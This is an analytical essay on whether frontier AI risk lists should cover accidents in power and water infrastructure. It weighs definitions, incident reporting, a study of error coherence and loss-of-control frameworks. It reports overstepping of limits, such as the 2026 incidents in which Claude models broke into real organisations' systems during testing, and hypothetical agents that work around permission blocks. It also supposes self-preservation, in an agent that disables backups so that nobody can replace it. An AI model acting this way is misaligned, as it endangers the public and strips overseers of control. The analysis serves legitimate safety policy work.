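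A hospital tool shows why the setting matters. Epic, a US health-records company, built a model to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The model did well in internal tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. Narayanan and Kapoor explain that it was trained partly on whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis. It was therefore partly predicting a diagnosis that someone had already made, using a clue that would be missing when a prediction would be useful. Its poor performance showed up at the hospitals, which fits the argument from operator control. But the developer had made the mistake when building the model, and a hospital could do little about it except stop using the model.

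The best objection to this argument is that many operators can't do what it requires of them. Crichton and colleagues reported that many infrastructure providers lack the expertise to implement AI systems, and a participant in their workshop called AI risk a "hot potato" that executives toss to one another. The factual question is whether an ordinary utility, not just the largest, can find a model's faults by testing it on site and build safeguards that catch the rest.

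### Much of the AI is narrow

Frontier risk lists apply to general-purpose models, which leads to an argument about coverage:

1. The AI that advises on or controls critical equipment is mostly narrow.
2. Frontier risk lists cover neither these narrow models nor most of the firms that make them.
3. A category on a list can reduce only the risks of the models that the list covers.
4. Therefore, adding accidents to frontier lists would leave most infrastructure accidents involving AI untouched.

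The Electric Reliability Council of Texas (ERCOT), which runs most of the state's grid, is a typical example. Its *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2025) describes machine learning that improves forecasts and gives control room staff real-time recommendations. A utility could build a tool like this, or buy it from a specialist vendor, without using a frontier model. Even when a frontier developer makes the narrow model, as Google does for Santee Cooper's weather forecasts, the developer's frontier safety framework is aimed at a different kind of system.

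Most of this AI is probably narrow, as the argument assumes, but the evidence is patchy. Crichton and colleagues noted that the US Department of Energy's summary of AI for controlling energy infrastructure did not specify whether the systems were generative or traditional. They also found that people were considering real-time control with humans in the loop as a future use.

The reply is that general-purpose models are already moving towards use in control rooms. In April 2026, the Electric Power Research Institute, whose members include utilities, presented aLLarMa, an application that uses a language model to answer questions about grid alarms and operational data, some of it in real time. EPRI (2026) introduced the tool by asking whether AI could be used safely with such data, so it is evidence of exploration, not of wide use. The disagreement is about how soon operators will rely on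 frontier models for decisions that can cause blackouts. The lists can wait if that takes twenty years, but if it takes three, a developer that starts writing tests only after the first accident will have started too late.

### Regulators already hold operators to account

Many infrastructure rules apply to results, such as a reliable supply, and don't ask what kind of software was involved. That supports a third argument:

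1. Operators already have legal duties to run a safe and reliable service, whatever might cause it to fail.
2. A duty that covers every cause also covers AI.
3. A second assessment by the developer would duplicate work and blur the question of who is responsible.
4. Therefore, sector regulators should deal with AI accidents under the rules they already have.

The Knight First Amendment Institute essay makes the first two points about high-risk sectors in general. It adds that aviation regulators held AI to existing safety standards instead of lowering them to encourage its use.

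Great Britain's energy regulator, Ofgem, takes much the same position. The second edition of its guidance, *Ethical AI use in the energy sector* (2026), calls the existing regulatory framework "appropriate to govern the use of AI". Ofgem notes that companies with energy licences must already meet conditions on matters such as operational capability. It also accepts that poorly managed AI in linked national infrastructure could cause power outages. It responds by helping companies apply the existing rules. Their governance need not be specific to AI, but it must take account of how AI differs from other software. Ofgem also runs an "AI Reg Lab", where companies can discuss unusual uses with it, and has proposed a controlled environment for testing systems before they go live.

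Ofgem's support for the argument is limited. It qualified its verdict with "based on our current understanding" and may change its approach as the technology develops. It assessed rules for the energy sector and took no position on what frontier developers should put on their risk lists.

The best reply starts from the same document, in which Ofgem says AI systems "cannot be fully tested, nor completely explained". A rule that assumes an operator can test its equipment thoroughly may therefore not work as intended. The rules also bind the licence holder more tightly than the model's developer. When Ofgem consulted on the first edition, respondents questioned whether the regulatory framework suited AI. According to Ofgem's *AI in the energy sector guidance consultation*, they also noted that the draft did not explicitly cover the responsibilities of third parties and companies without licences.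 Ofgem says its revisions fully addressed these concerns, and it now aims the guidance at AI developers too, but good-practice guidance doesn't give a developer the duties of a licence holder.

A utility can be fully accountable for a blackout that nobody knew how to prevent, so the case for leaving accidents to operators and regulators depends on whether existing rules make operators find AI faults before an accident or mostly determine who pays afterwards.

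### A list of everything sets no priorities

The fourth argument is about the attention of the people who use the lists:

1. Each risk on a list needs tests, thresholds, safeguards and someone to decide whether the remaining risk is acceptable.
2. Developers have a limited number of people who can do this well.
3. AI could contribute to serious accidents in almost any industry, so a list open to all of them would become very long.
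4. Therefore, developers should keep the list for the few risks that most need their attention and leave the rest to others.

If infrastructure accidents qualify, it is hard to see why errors in hospitals, chemical plants or air traffic control should not. OpenAI's test of whether a risk is "net new" is one way to keep the list short. Narayanan and Kapoor say in the Knight First Amendment Institute essay that governments should invest more in long-standing dangers such as pandemics, but that "reframing existing risks as AI risks" and putting AI-specific measures first would be "highly counterproductive". The same could be true of power cuts, since a utility that needs better winter protection for its lines gains little if the available money and expertise go into testing chatbots.

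Researchers at SaferAI, an organisation that works on managing AI risks, say in *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Campos, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) that a developer should leave out a known risk only if scientists agree that it is negligible or unlikely to apply to the model, and should document the reason. But they also say developers should prioritise the most severe and probable harms, so a developer could consider accidents once, record its reasoning and spend most of its effort elsewhere.

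That reply addresses the worry about priorities but doesn't show that accidents should be a high priority. Campos and colleagues give, as an example of a risk limit, a maximum yearly chance that a language model helps someone damage critical infrastructure, which is an attack rather than an accident. They also say that regulators should ideally set such limits, as the US Federal Aviation Administration does for catastrophic aircraft failures. To settle the matter, someone would have to estimate how likely and how deadly AI accidents in infrastructure are compared with the risks already on the lists, and how much work on those risks a new category would displace.

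### Whether better models shrink the problem

Another argument is that a more capable model should make fewer mistakes at a given task, such as noticing that a sensor has frozen, but would be more useful to someone planning a cyberattack. If developers must choose, they should therefore watch the dangers that grow with capability and let ordinary progress reduce the others.

Narayanan and Kapoor themselves provide some of the best material for a reply. Their 2025 essay describes a "capability-reliability gap" that keeps appearing when people try to turn impressive AI into dependable products. Self-driving cars took more than two decades, partly because developers could not safely let them learn from mistakes on public roads. In February 2026, Narayanan, Kapoor and Stephan Rabanser published a paper on the same gap in AI agents. According to a summary by Harvard's Berkman Klein Center (2026),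 they want developers to measure reliability separately from accuracy because reliability has lagged. An operator needs to know how often a model is right, whether it fails in the same conditions every time, and whether anything warns of the failure.

Accidents may not become rarer even if models make fewer errors per decision. Suppose a new model makes half as many dangerous errors per decision, and a utility responds by letting it make three times as many unchecked decisions. The expected number of dangerous errors rises by half. The argument works only if error rates fall faster than operators' reliance on the models grows. Testing can measure error rates, but reliance is harder to measure. The inventories that New York ordered from its utilities could provide a first estimate of it.

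## The case for a separate category

The case for treating AI accidents as a separate risk is older than the frontier risk lists. In July 2021, two years before METR introduced the idea of frontier safety policies, Arnold and Toner (2021) urged the US government in *AI Accidents* to prepare for such accidents. Both worked at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a policy research centre at Georgetown University. They agreed that deliberate misuse of AI deserved attention, but thought accidental disasters were also an urgent concern because companies and governments were preparing to put fragile software into critical systems.

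### Warnings from 2021 to 2026

Arnold and Toner sorted failures by what goes wrong technically. In a *robustness* failure, abnormal or unexpected inputs make the system malfunction. In a *specification* failure, the system pursues something slightly different from what its designer or operator intended. In an *assurance* failure, people cannot adequately monitor or control the system while it runs.

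Two of their fictional scenarios follow the same utility, whose software switches power plants on and off according to predicted profit. An engineer at the regional grid operator accidentally puts simulated data into a public feed, showing a huge oversupply of power. The mistake lasts a few seconds, but by then the software has shut down several large plants and blacked out the region. The utility installs a new version that discards implausible data. During a long heatwave, the new version raises and lowers output rapidly to profit from price differences, because its objective does not include wear on the turbines. In the fifth week, dozens of turbines fail and the blackouts return. The data filter is the kind of conventional safeguard that Narayanan and Kapoor favour, and it works, but it does not correct a badly chosen objective.

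In an example of an assurance failure from the same brief, software that distributes ambulances among New York's hospitals starts sending them all to a few hospitals in Queens on New Year's Day. The dispatchers notice but don't intervene, because the software's earlier odd decisions had always turned out well.

Arnold and Toner invented these stories, basing most of them on real incidents. The stories show how an accident could happen, but they can't be used to estimate how often accidents will occur. The brief's definition of an accident also covers more than malfunctions. In one scenario, insurgents fool a military targeting system, which is an attack. In another, an autopilot overrides its pilots, which is closer to a loss of control.

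In the brief, Arnold and Toner also gave an early reply to the argument that better models will shrink the problem. They expected improvements in AI and pressure from consumers to help, but not enough, because organisations replace software slowly. Airlines, stock exchanges and federal agencies still relied on COBOL, a programming language from 1960. A utility could likewise run a model from 2020 for decades, and its customers would not benefit from a more reliable successor until the utility installed it.

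In 2024, Crichton and colleagues, also writing for CSET, distinguished failures and vulnerabilities in the AI that operators install from the malicious use of AI against those operators. In February 2026, the consultancy Gartner predicted that misconfigured AI would shut down national critical infrastructure in a G20 country by 2028, but it did not publish a method.

The Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a US think tank, made the most recent case on December 3, 2026, after a year of research. In *Load-Bearing*, Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky (2026) argue that AI is becoming essential to managing the energy grid, keeping transport safe and protecting communications networks, while few guardrails exist for its most acute risks. They compare this with the 1990s, when utilities gradually connected their systems to the internet, exposing themselves to cyber threats they have struggled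 with ever since. They think the stakes are now higher. A model that fails at a bank might produce a needless fraud alert, but if an AI-enabled control system fails at a utility, "the power might go out and pipes run dry".

They also argue that infrastructure and AI depend on each other, because AI needs data centres, power, water and telecommunications. They add that AI is likely to displace workers gradually, which increases reliance on it and leaves people fewer chances to intervene in real time or reverse course.

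The same authors took a similar approach to cloud computing in *Cloud Reassurance* (2024), which dealt with society's dependence on a few large providers. According to PreventionWeb's summary, they looked beyond cybersecurity to rare but severe failures that natural disasters or operational problems might cause. They now write that several large cloud outages have demonstrated the risks they foresaw.

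Pendleton and colleagues recommend a resilience programme for AI, based on what engineers and regulators learned when earlier technologies entered critical systems. They want AI development to meet well-established standards and practices for resilience, and they address their recommendations to every branch of the US federal and state governments, to companies and to non-governmental bodies. Private investors are expected to spend hundreds of billions of dollars on AI, and Pendleton and colleagues think this momentum is strong enough to absorb the extra cost of resilience. They stress timing because fixing problems or reversing course could become prohibitively expensive once operators have built AI deeply into their systems.

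Robert Kolasky, who formerly led CISA's National Risk Management Center, had earlier proposed a more specific measure in HSToday's *From Code to Concrete*, which was to stress-test the infrastructure AI depends on to make sure that the failure of one component does not cause a system-wide outage. A utility could apply the same idea to the AI it uses by checking what happens to the grid when the model gives a wrong answer.

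Carnegie's comparison with the internet supports acting early more than a separate category for accidents, because the internet's later problems came largely from attackers. The point about displaced workers is more relevant. In the ice storm, the dispatchers could have overruled the model because they still knew how to run the grid without it. If the utility stops employing people with that knowledge, it loses this safeguard without having decided to.

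### Why list accidents at all

Arnold and Toner wrote before frontier risk lists existed, and much of Carnegie's reasoning would support rules for operators as well as it supports rules for developers. The argument for adding accidents to developers' lists therefore needs further support, starting with the size of the harm. The ice storm does enough harm to pass the thresholds in California's SB 53, and a household without heating is in the same danger whether a hacker or a bad AI recommendation caused the outage. Legislators who want to prevent harm on that scale need a reason to exclude one of its causes.

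Nobody has good figures on how often AI accidents happen, which weakens the possible objection that they are too rare to matter. *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures* (Williams and Yampolskiy, 2021) reviewed the 92 incidents then in a public database of AI failures and found some malicious intent in only eight. Those eight included a video-game AI that exploited a bug and bots that kept undoing each other's edits on Wikipedia. Because the count gives such cases the same weight as a disaster, it is a poor guide to which cause will kill the most people.

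Defences against attackers and rogue systems would not have prevented the ice storm accident. Developers refuse to help hackers, guard their model weights and look for signs that a model is deceiving them. These measures don't stop a model from misreading a frozen sensor for a legitimate customer. Much work on resilience is also motivated by attacks. OT Cyber Coalition's *The Missing Pillar of AI Security*, a November 2026 report based on four roundtables with nearly 70 participants, argues that operational resilience must become a central objective of US AI security policy. It responds to attackers' use of AI to find vulnerabilities and target industrial controllers, and its 18 recommendations include stronger baseline cybersecurity and the use of AI in cyber defence.

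Some defences help with both attacks and accidents. For example, a utility that can run its grid by hand will recover faster from either. The claim that existing defences miss accidents is therefore stronger for the safeguards that developers build into models than for those that operators build around them.

Developers test reliability whether or not it is a listed risk, because customers want products that work. Supporters of a separate category therefore overstate their case when they also argue that developers don't test or report what isn't on the list. But without a listed risk, nobody outside the company can insist on a test with frozen sensors, see the result or delay a release because of it. Shanghai AI Laboratory defined a class of infrastructure accidents and then published a set of tests that left them out, so listing a risk is not enough to ensure that it is tested.

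The best reason to involve developers is that they may be the only people who can see certain patterns of failure. Arnold and Toner warned that checking a small sample of decisions can show that a system behaves acceptably on average, but gives no confidence about extreme cases. Suppose a model makes a particular dangerous error once in every 10,000 recommendations, and a utility asks it for 2,000 recommendations a year. The utility has only about an 18% chance of seeing the error in a given year. A developer that serves 50 such utilities can expect ten cases a year, if its customers recognise the errors and report them. The developer also knows what data it used for training and what it changed between versions.

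An operator knows its own plant best, but that knowledge won't reveal an error that has so far happened only at other utilities, which weakens the argument from operator control.

### Why capability thresholds don't fit

Frontier risk lists mostly use capability thresholds, with rules of the form "if the model can do X, apply safeguard Y". For example, if a model can help a novice make a biological weapon, its developer must block such requests and protect the model's weights. Testers can look for that ability in a laboratory before release, and a few clear successes are enough to show that the model has it.

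A malfunction means that a system is not reliable enough for a particular use. Reliability is the probability that a system does a given task correctly under given conditions, and a few successes are weak evidence of it. To be 95% confident that a model makes a dangerous error less than once in 10,000 recommendations, testers would need about 30,000 independent trials without such an error. The trials would also have to resemble the conditions of use, since a model that gives 30,000 correct answers in mild weather could still make dangerous errors in an ice storm.

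A developer could not adopt a single error rate as its threshold for every use. A utility might tolerate mistakes in 1% of its draft customer letters, because an employee reads them before they go out. The same rate would be intolerable for advice on how much power a line can carry.

Some accidents come from the way components interact, even when none of them is faulty. Williams and Yampolskiy draw on normal accident theory, which the sociologist Charles Perrow set out in 1984. Perrow argued that accidents are inevitable when a system's parts are tightly coupled, meaning that a disturbance in one quickly affects the others, and interact in ways too complex for operators to understand as they happen. A model could pass every test and still contribute to such an accident, for instance by moving power to another line at the same moment as an automatic controller does.

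One way to avoid this problem is to make the rule depend on use, so that a developer who offers a model for X must show that the model does X reliably enough under conditions Z. Somebody then has to know what people use the model for and decide how reliable is enough. Four possible designs handle this differently.

### Four designs

| Design | Who must do what | What it would catch | What it would miss |
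|---|---|---|---|
| A full category with reliability tests | Frontier developers test each new model on simulated infrastructure tasks, and restrict it if it does badly | Faults that would appear at most sites, such as trusting a frozen sensor | Faults in one utility's set-up, and narrow models |
| A clause covering any cause of large harm | Developers assess every foreseeable way their models could cause harm above a set threshold | Types of accident that nobody thought to list, in any industry | Smaller accidents, and risks that a developer wrongly dismisses |
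| Duties for declared infrastructure uses | Operators declare how they use a model, and its developer tests it for that use and tells them of known faults | Control-room uses like the one in the ice storm | Undeclared uses, and models that people download and run themselves |
| Shared incident reporting | Operators and developers report accidents and near misses to the same body | Repeated faults, including ones that nobody foresaw | The first accident, and errors that nobody traces to AI |

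A full category would need tests that developers don't have to design and grade themselves. In 2021, Arnold and Toner proposed that Congress fund a National AI Testbed at the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), with standard datasets, code and environments for stress-testing AI systems. The testbed could include a frozen-sensor test. One drawback is that every frontier release would need testing, including models that no utility ever uses. Utilities might also treat a pass as permission to skip their own tests, although only a failure would be conclusive.

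A clause covering any cause would be the easiest to write. Legislators could keep SB 53's figures and delete its three routes to harm, or restore something like SB 1047's clause on other grave harms of comparable severity. They would also not have to explain why the law lists blackouts but not hospital errors. However, the best evidence on how such a clause would work is the EU Code's open-ended duty, which so far has not added any risks to the four on OpenAI's public list. Under a duty to consider everything, a developer can address accidents in a single paragraph. Because the figures apply to single incidents, the clause would also not cover ten blackouts that each killed five people.

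Duties for declared uses fit the problem best because they link the test to a task. They could also be proportionate. Sharma and Pursiainen (2026), in *Resilience Meets Autonomy*, argue that AI built for statistically representable uncertainty struggles with cascading failures and crises that exceed its training assumptions. They propose limiting its autonomy and match four modes of oversight to infrastructure sectors according to task complexity, risk level and the severity of consequences. A developer's duties could follow the same scale, requiring little for a model that summarises maintenance records and much more for one that recommends line limits.

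The weakness is that the duties depend on the declaration. To escape them, a developer might ban infrastructure use in its terms of service while utilities kept using its model through another company's software. An engineer might paste readings into a general chatbot during an emergency without telling anyone. Agents make the problem worse. *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* (Matias and Zhang, 2026) notes that people had deployed and downloaded hundreds of thousands of AI agent tools by early 2026. Half of the downloaded agents were designed to work in unconstrained environments, and most of those could take actions such as browsing the web or controlling a computer. The developer of the underlying model cannot test for an infrastructure use if the agent's maker never planned one. New York's order to its utilities to list their AI uses is a partial remedy, since a regulator could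 pass the relevant entries to developers.

Shared incident reporting has the longest history in other industries. Arnold and Toner pointed to the US National Transportation Safety Board's database of aviation incidents, and to the centres through which companies and government share intelligence on cyber threats. They suggested that the government could protect confidential commercial information in the reports, set common reporting standards or make some disclosures mandatory. They also wanted near misses included, which matters for rare faults because dispatchers who notice a frozen sensor in time learn the same thing about the model as those who notice it too late.

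The US government began to build an incident reporting system in October 2026, but only for reports from AI developers. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes what prompted it. Anthropic had disclosed that a model it was testing failed to load a practice copy of a government form, found the real one on a State Department website and filed 20 incomplete visa applications. The White House's new Super Intelligence Force then told developers to report any incident with their models at once and to repair the damage promptly. Days later it asked Emil Michael, a senior Pentagon official, to design a channel for labs to report breaches, hacks and other incidents to the federal government.

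"Other incidents" might include ordinary errors in a control room. But a developer can report only the incidents it knows about, and a utility may never tell the developer that the model gave bad advice before a blackout. Matias and Zhang argue for independent reporting that also extends beyond frontier models, because open models and agents now pose risks too. Such reporting would cover the narrow models that infrastructure mostly relies on today, which none of the duties on frontier developers would cover.

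Reporting is the most sensible design to start with, because it requires no agreement on an acceptable error rate and would supply the figures that the other designs lack. If reports showed the same fault at several utilities, a regulator would know which test to require and for which use. But reporting could not have saved anyone in the first ice storm, so for uses in which the first accident could be very large, it would make sense to require tests before the reports come in.

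### A draft definition

Any of these designs needs a definition that an operator can apply in the days after an accident. One possible sentence is:

An AI infrastructure malfunction is an event in which people give an AI system a task in good faith, but its output or action is wrong for that task and contributes materially to a serious failure of critical infrastructure. The event involves no attacker and no system that resists or evades control.

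"Wrong for the task" includes a model that computes as its developer intended but receives temperatures in the wrong units. It excludes a sound forecast that gave a cold spell a 5% chance, even if the cold spell arrives. "Serious" would need a numerical threshold. Legislators could use SB 53's threshold for a category on a risk list and set a much lower one for incident reports.

Suppose a software vendor sends a utility a faulty update, and the control room loses its view of the grid. The definition covers the accident if the update installed a worse AI model, and excludes it if AI played no part. The difficult case is an ordinary program in which an AI agent wrote the faulty code. The definition applies because the code was wrong for its task, and it could eventually cover a large share of software accidents as vendors use AI for more of their programming. An exception for code that a person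 had reviewed and approved would also exclude the ice storm, because the dispatchers approved the model's advice. It is probably better to accept the broad reading and rely on the threshold of harm to limit how many accidents qualify.

Suppose an engineer at a water company asks an agent to remove some old test servers, and the agent confuses two similar names and deletes the live system that schedules the pumps. If homes lose water, this is a malfunction, even if the company was careless in giving the agent permission to delete live systems. If staff restore the schedule from a backup before the pressure drops, it is a near miss. If the agent got around a block on its permissions to finish the job, the case falls outside the definition, which excludes systems that evade control. Investigators would need a record of the agent's actions to know which of these had happened.

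If staff misapply a correct recommendation, the definition treats the resulting accident as human error. For example, a model might advise a dispatcher to reduce the flow on one line, and the dispatcher reduces it on another. CFR's *Scaling Intelligence* describes a different kind of incident, at Meta in March 2026, in which an AI agent posted incorrect guidance to an internal forum and an employee who followed it exposed sensitive data for nearly two hours. No infrastructure failed, but a similar accident at a utility would still fall under the definition, even though a person chose to act on the guidance, because the guidance itself was wrong.

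The dispatcher's mistake is harder to classify if the screen showed the two lines under nearly identical labels. Arnold and Toner note that investigators have blamed poor interface design for ship collisions and plane crashes. If the display is part of the AI system, a misleading display is a wrong output and the accident counts as an AI malfunction. If another company supplied the display, the model's developer could reasonably say that its product had worked. An incident-reporting duty should cover the accident in either case, because if several utilities misread the same correct advice, the screen probably needs to be redesigned.

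## Telling a malfunction from an attack or a loss of control

People on both sides of the debate over a separate category for accidents assume that investigators can tell a malfunction from an attack or a loss of control. Others argue that investigators often can't, because the three classes have no clear boundaries between them, so a separate category would depend on a distinction nobody can make.

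*The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) sorts AI risks by what is mainly responsible for them: a person who misuses the system, a system whose aims conflict with human intentions, or the interaction of many systems and institutions. The categories are meant to show where someone could intervene. But Grey and Segerie expect most real risks to combine several causes, and they cite an analysis of more than 1,600 documented AI risks in which many fit no single category. Accidents have no category of their own. Grey and Segerie treat them, like competitive pressure, as a "risk amplifier" that makes every other risk more likely and more severe.

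A category can be useful even if some cases are hard to classify. Courts separate murder from manslaughter although some killings are hard to place. If unclear cases were enough to reject a category, they would also count against loss of control, which most frontier risk lists already include. Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, note that some researchers reserve the term for a permanent loss of human oversight, while others apply it to temporary deviations from intended behaviour. They also find that neither SB 53 nor the EU Code defines it fully enough to guide consistent oversight. Supporters of the third view need to show that many accidents fall near the boundary, and that how they are classified has important consequences.

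### Three tests

An investigator could ask whether a person intended harm, whether the system was pursuing its own goal, or whether people could have stopped it in time.

| Case | Did a person intend harm? | Did the system pursue its own goal? | Could people stop it in time? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A model misreads frozen sensors and dispatchers accept its advice | No | No | Yes, if they noticed |
| An intruder feeds the same model false readings | Yes | No | Yes, if they noticed |
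| A closed-loop controller misjudges a voltage and disconnects a substation within two seconds | No | No | No |
| An agent gradually disables a utility's backups so that nobody can replace it | No | Yes | Yes, if they noticed |
| An agent works around a block on its permissions to finish a clean-up job | No | No | Depends on how fast it works |

Frozen sensors and an intruder can produce the same readings and lead the model to make the same error, so investigators can't distinguish an accident from an attack by examining the model alone. They have to check the access logs and inspect the ice-covered line. A person can also act deliberately without intending the harm that follows. For example, a thief who cuts a sensor cable to sell the copper may cause a blackout without meaning to.

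The fast controller is a malfunction if the test is whether the system has a goal of its own, but a loss of control if the test is whether people have time to intervene. The agent that disables backups gets the opposite result on each test, because it has a goal of its own but works slowly enough for people to intervene. The clean-up agent has no goal beyond its job, and people may have had plenty of time to stop it, so it may count as a malfunction on both tests. However, the draft definition of a malfunction excludes it because it evaded a control.

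Police and courts have long experience judging intent, but researchers have only recently tried to measure whether an AI system's errors look like the pursuit of a goal, or to define how much time people need to stop such a system.

### Consistent and inconsistent errors

One way to look for a goal is to give a system the same task many times. Its failures should be similar if it is pursuing the wrong goal and vary if it is behaving inconsistently. *The Hot Mess of AI* (Hägele, Gema and colleagues, 2026) turned this idea into a measurement. Its title comes from an earlier essay by Sohl-Dickstein (2023), a member of the project, who argued that fears about misaligned superintelligence assume a "supercoherent" machine, although humans, apparently the smartest creatures on the planet, are often a "hot mess" of inconsistent behaviour.

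The measurement splits a model's average error into two parts:

Error = Bias² + Variance

Bias is the distance between the model's average answer and the right one. Variance measures how far its answers scatter around that average. Hägele and colleagues define error-incoherence as variance divided by error. It is 0 if the model always makes the same mistake and 1 if its mistakes come only from scatter.

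Suppose a power line can safely carry 100 megawatts, and a utility asks a model for the limit many times. Half the answers are 100 and half are 120. The average is 110, so the bias is 10 and its square is 100. Every answer is 10 away from the average, so the variance is also 100. The error is the sum of the two, 200, and half of it comes from variance, so the error-incoherence is 0.5.

A better model gives 99 half the time and 105 the other half. Its average is 102, its squared bias is 4 and its variance is 9. The error has fallen from 200 to 13, but the error-incoherence has risen to 9/13, or about 0.69. Error-incoherence is the share of the error that comes from variance, so it can rise even when the total error falls.

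The main experiments used Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and Alibaba's Qwen3 family, all from 2025. The models answered multiple-choice questions on science and general knowledge, fixed bugs in real software, and responded to questions designed to reveal risky attitudes in AI systems. Hägele and colleagues generally collected at least 30 answers to each question. Since the error in a multiple-choice answer can't be measured in megawatts, they used an equivalent split for probabilities. For the software, they recorded which automated checks the repaired code passed.

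The clearest result is that variance made up a larger share of the models' error the longer they reasoned or the more actions they took. Harder questions take more reasoning, which could explain this, so Hägele and colleagues also compared attempts at the same question. The longer attempts were about as accurate as the shorter ones, but their errors were markedly less consistent. This makes difficulty a less likely explanation but doesn't establish the cause. Some questions may have more wrong answers that seem plausible after a long argument than after a short one, whichever model is answering.

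The results on model size were mixed. In the Qwen3 family, larger models made more consistent errors on easy questions. On the hardest questions they tended to make less consistent errors, but the trend was noisy. The researchers also trained small models to imitate a step-by-step search for the lowest point of a mathematical surface. As these models got larger, their bias fell faster than their variance, which suggests that they learned the right target sooner than they learned to reach it reliably. In the paper's survey, one group ranked animals, people, organisations and AI models by intelligence, and another ranked them by coherence. Those ranked as more intelligent tended to be ranked as less coherent, though this is evidence about human opinion more than about machines.

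Averaging several answers divides the variance by the number of answers but does not change the bias. If the utility averaged four answers from the first model, the variance would fall from 100 to 25 and the error-incoherence to 0.2. The expected limit would still be 110 megawatts, 10 too many. Hägele and colleagues add that averaging is impractical for an agent acting in the world, because usually nobody can reset the world and let the agent try again.

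From these results, Hägele and colleagues infer that future AI may sometimes cause "industrial accidents" through unpredictable misbehaviour, but is less likely to pursue a misaligned goal consistently. In their blog post, they imagine a reactor melting down because the AI in charge, which meant to keep it running, became absorbed in French poetry instead. However, they still expect problems from goals that developers train into a system by mistake. Arnold and Toner's utility software, whose objective left out turbine wear, is an example.

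If the inference is right, it supports having a category for accidents, because developers who look mainly for scheming would be watching for the rarer failure. The inference drew strong criticism on LessWrong, a forum where researchers and amateurs discuss AI risk. RobertM's main complaint in *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case* (2026) is that the paper defines "incoherence" technically for its experiments but uses the everyday meaning in its conclusions. A model with a tiny bias and a slightly larger variance would count as highly incoherent, yet it could be extremely good at achieving a goal. RobertM also thought the results on model size tended to contradict the paper's headline claim. In Gemma 3, a family of Google models, the larger models made more consistent errors on four of five groups of questions. RobertM accepted the finding about length but didn't think any of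 these experiments justified conclusions about superintelligent systems.

The researchers conceded part of this. One replied that "cross-sample error-consistency" would be a more precise name and that some of the writing had overstated the implications. Sohl-Dickstein apologised for a blog post written much more hastily than the paper and revised it. He defended the paper itself, arguing that greater intelligence did not consistently make errors more coherent, while the effect of length was extremely robust. He also preferred a model with high variance and low bias, because any wrong goal it pursued would be unlikely to stay the same across copies or over time. He wrote that deception would show up as bias, since a deceptive system would keep producing the same unwanted outcome. But tests would not reveal that bias if the system behaved well whenever it was tested.

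An ordinary malfunction in infrastructure can be consistent. The model in the ice storm treats a frozen reading as spare capacity, and it might do so every time. Its error would then be all bias and no variance, a pattern Hägele and colleagues associate with misalignment. The same goes for the demand model that receives Celsius instead of Fahrenheit. RobertM made a related point about the small trained models, whose bias came from a lack of ability rather than an inclination to do something else. Consistency therefore can't be the test for whether a model has a goal, but engineers can still use it to judge whether asking the model again would catch the error.

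### Whether people could stop it in time

Carlucci and colleagues avoid the problem of goals by defining loss of control in terms of what people can do. For AI agents used inside a frontier laboratory, they say control is lost when people can no longer reliably constrain, audit, reverse or halt the changes an AI makes to code, infrastructure, evaluation or deployment "within the time window required to prevent serious organisational or societal harms".

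One study applied three methods of safety analysis to a generic laboratory reconstructed from public documents. One method, Systems-Theoretic Process Analysis, looks for commands that become unsafe when given wrongly, too late or not at all. In the study's example, the safety team correctly decides to shut down an agent, but the order arrives after the harmful output. A slow approval procedure or a warning stuck in a queue might cause the delay without any component breaking. Another method compares the laboratory's published rules with each other. It showed that the rules name a controller with authority to widen an AI system's deployment, but none with authority to narrow it.

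The third, the Functional Resonance Analysis Method, looks for ordinary variations in work that combine into a hazard. For example, staff grant exceptions to an agent's permissions and never withdraw them. The agent produces more code while the number of reviewers stays the same. Engineers calibrate the monitors for one model, and then a new model replaces it. Reviewers read the agent's explanation before its code, then look for confirmation of that explanation in the code. Carlucci and colleagues note that none of these patterns requires strategic intent. A laboratory or utility could therefore lose control of a system that has no goal of its own.

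Would a fast but ordinary fault count as a loss of control? If the controller disconnects a substation within two seconds and an operator needs twenty seconds to notice and respond, nobody could have halted it. The definition includes generic software problems only if they plausibly contribute to the loss of control, and the analysis behind it leaves out society's critical infrastructure, so applying the definition to a grid extends it.

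A protective relay also acts faster than any person, but no engineer would call a working relay a loss of control, because people decide in advance when it may trip and they test it. The definition includes several forms of control besides halting. If a separate device limits how far the AI controller can move the voltage, people still constrain the controller even though they can't stop it in time. On the most sensible reading, a fast fault is a loss of control only if nothing people set up beforehand could contain or undo it before it caused serious harm.

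The definition also describes a state rather than an event. A fast controller without any independent limit would be out of control from the day the utility switched it on, even if it never made a mistake. The same wrong output would be a malfunction at a utility that had fitted a limiter and a loss of control at one that hadn't. The definition is a good way to decide which safeguards to install, but it is less useful for explaining what went wrong with the model, since the model did the same thing in both places.

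Even the ice storm is a less clear case under this test than it first appears. The dispatchers could have switched the model off at any moment, but they couldn't see a reason to because the sensors had frozen. They kept control if having the switch is enough, but not if "reliably" means they must also learn in time that they need it. The second reading would turn a large share of ordinary accidents into losses of control, so the first reading is the more useful one.

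### The Claude incidents

The tests also give different answers in a real case from 2026, although it involved no infrastructure accident. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) disclosed on July 30 that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to the systems of three real organisations. Anthropic had been testing the models' hacking ability against fictional targets and had told them that they had no internet access, but they did have access because of a misunderstanding with an outside testing company. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reported that the models appeared to have stayed focused on the assigned tests rather than pursued independent goals.

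Anthropic at first called the incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure", though it admitted that the distinction was not perfectly sharp. The harness is the software and set-up around a model. In September, after finding a fourth incident, Anthropic revised that judgement and described the models' conduct as misaligned. It said they had shown biased reasoning, interpreting evidence selectively to justify carrying on, and recklessness, a willingness to risk harm to finish the task.

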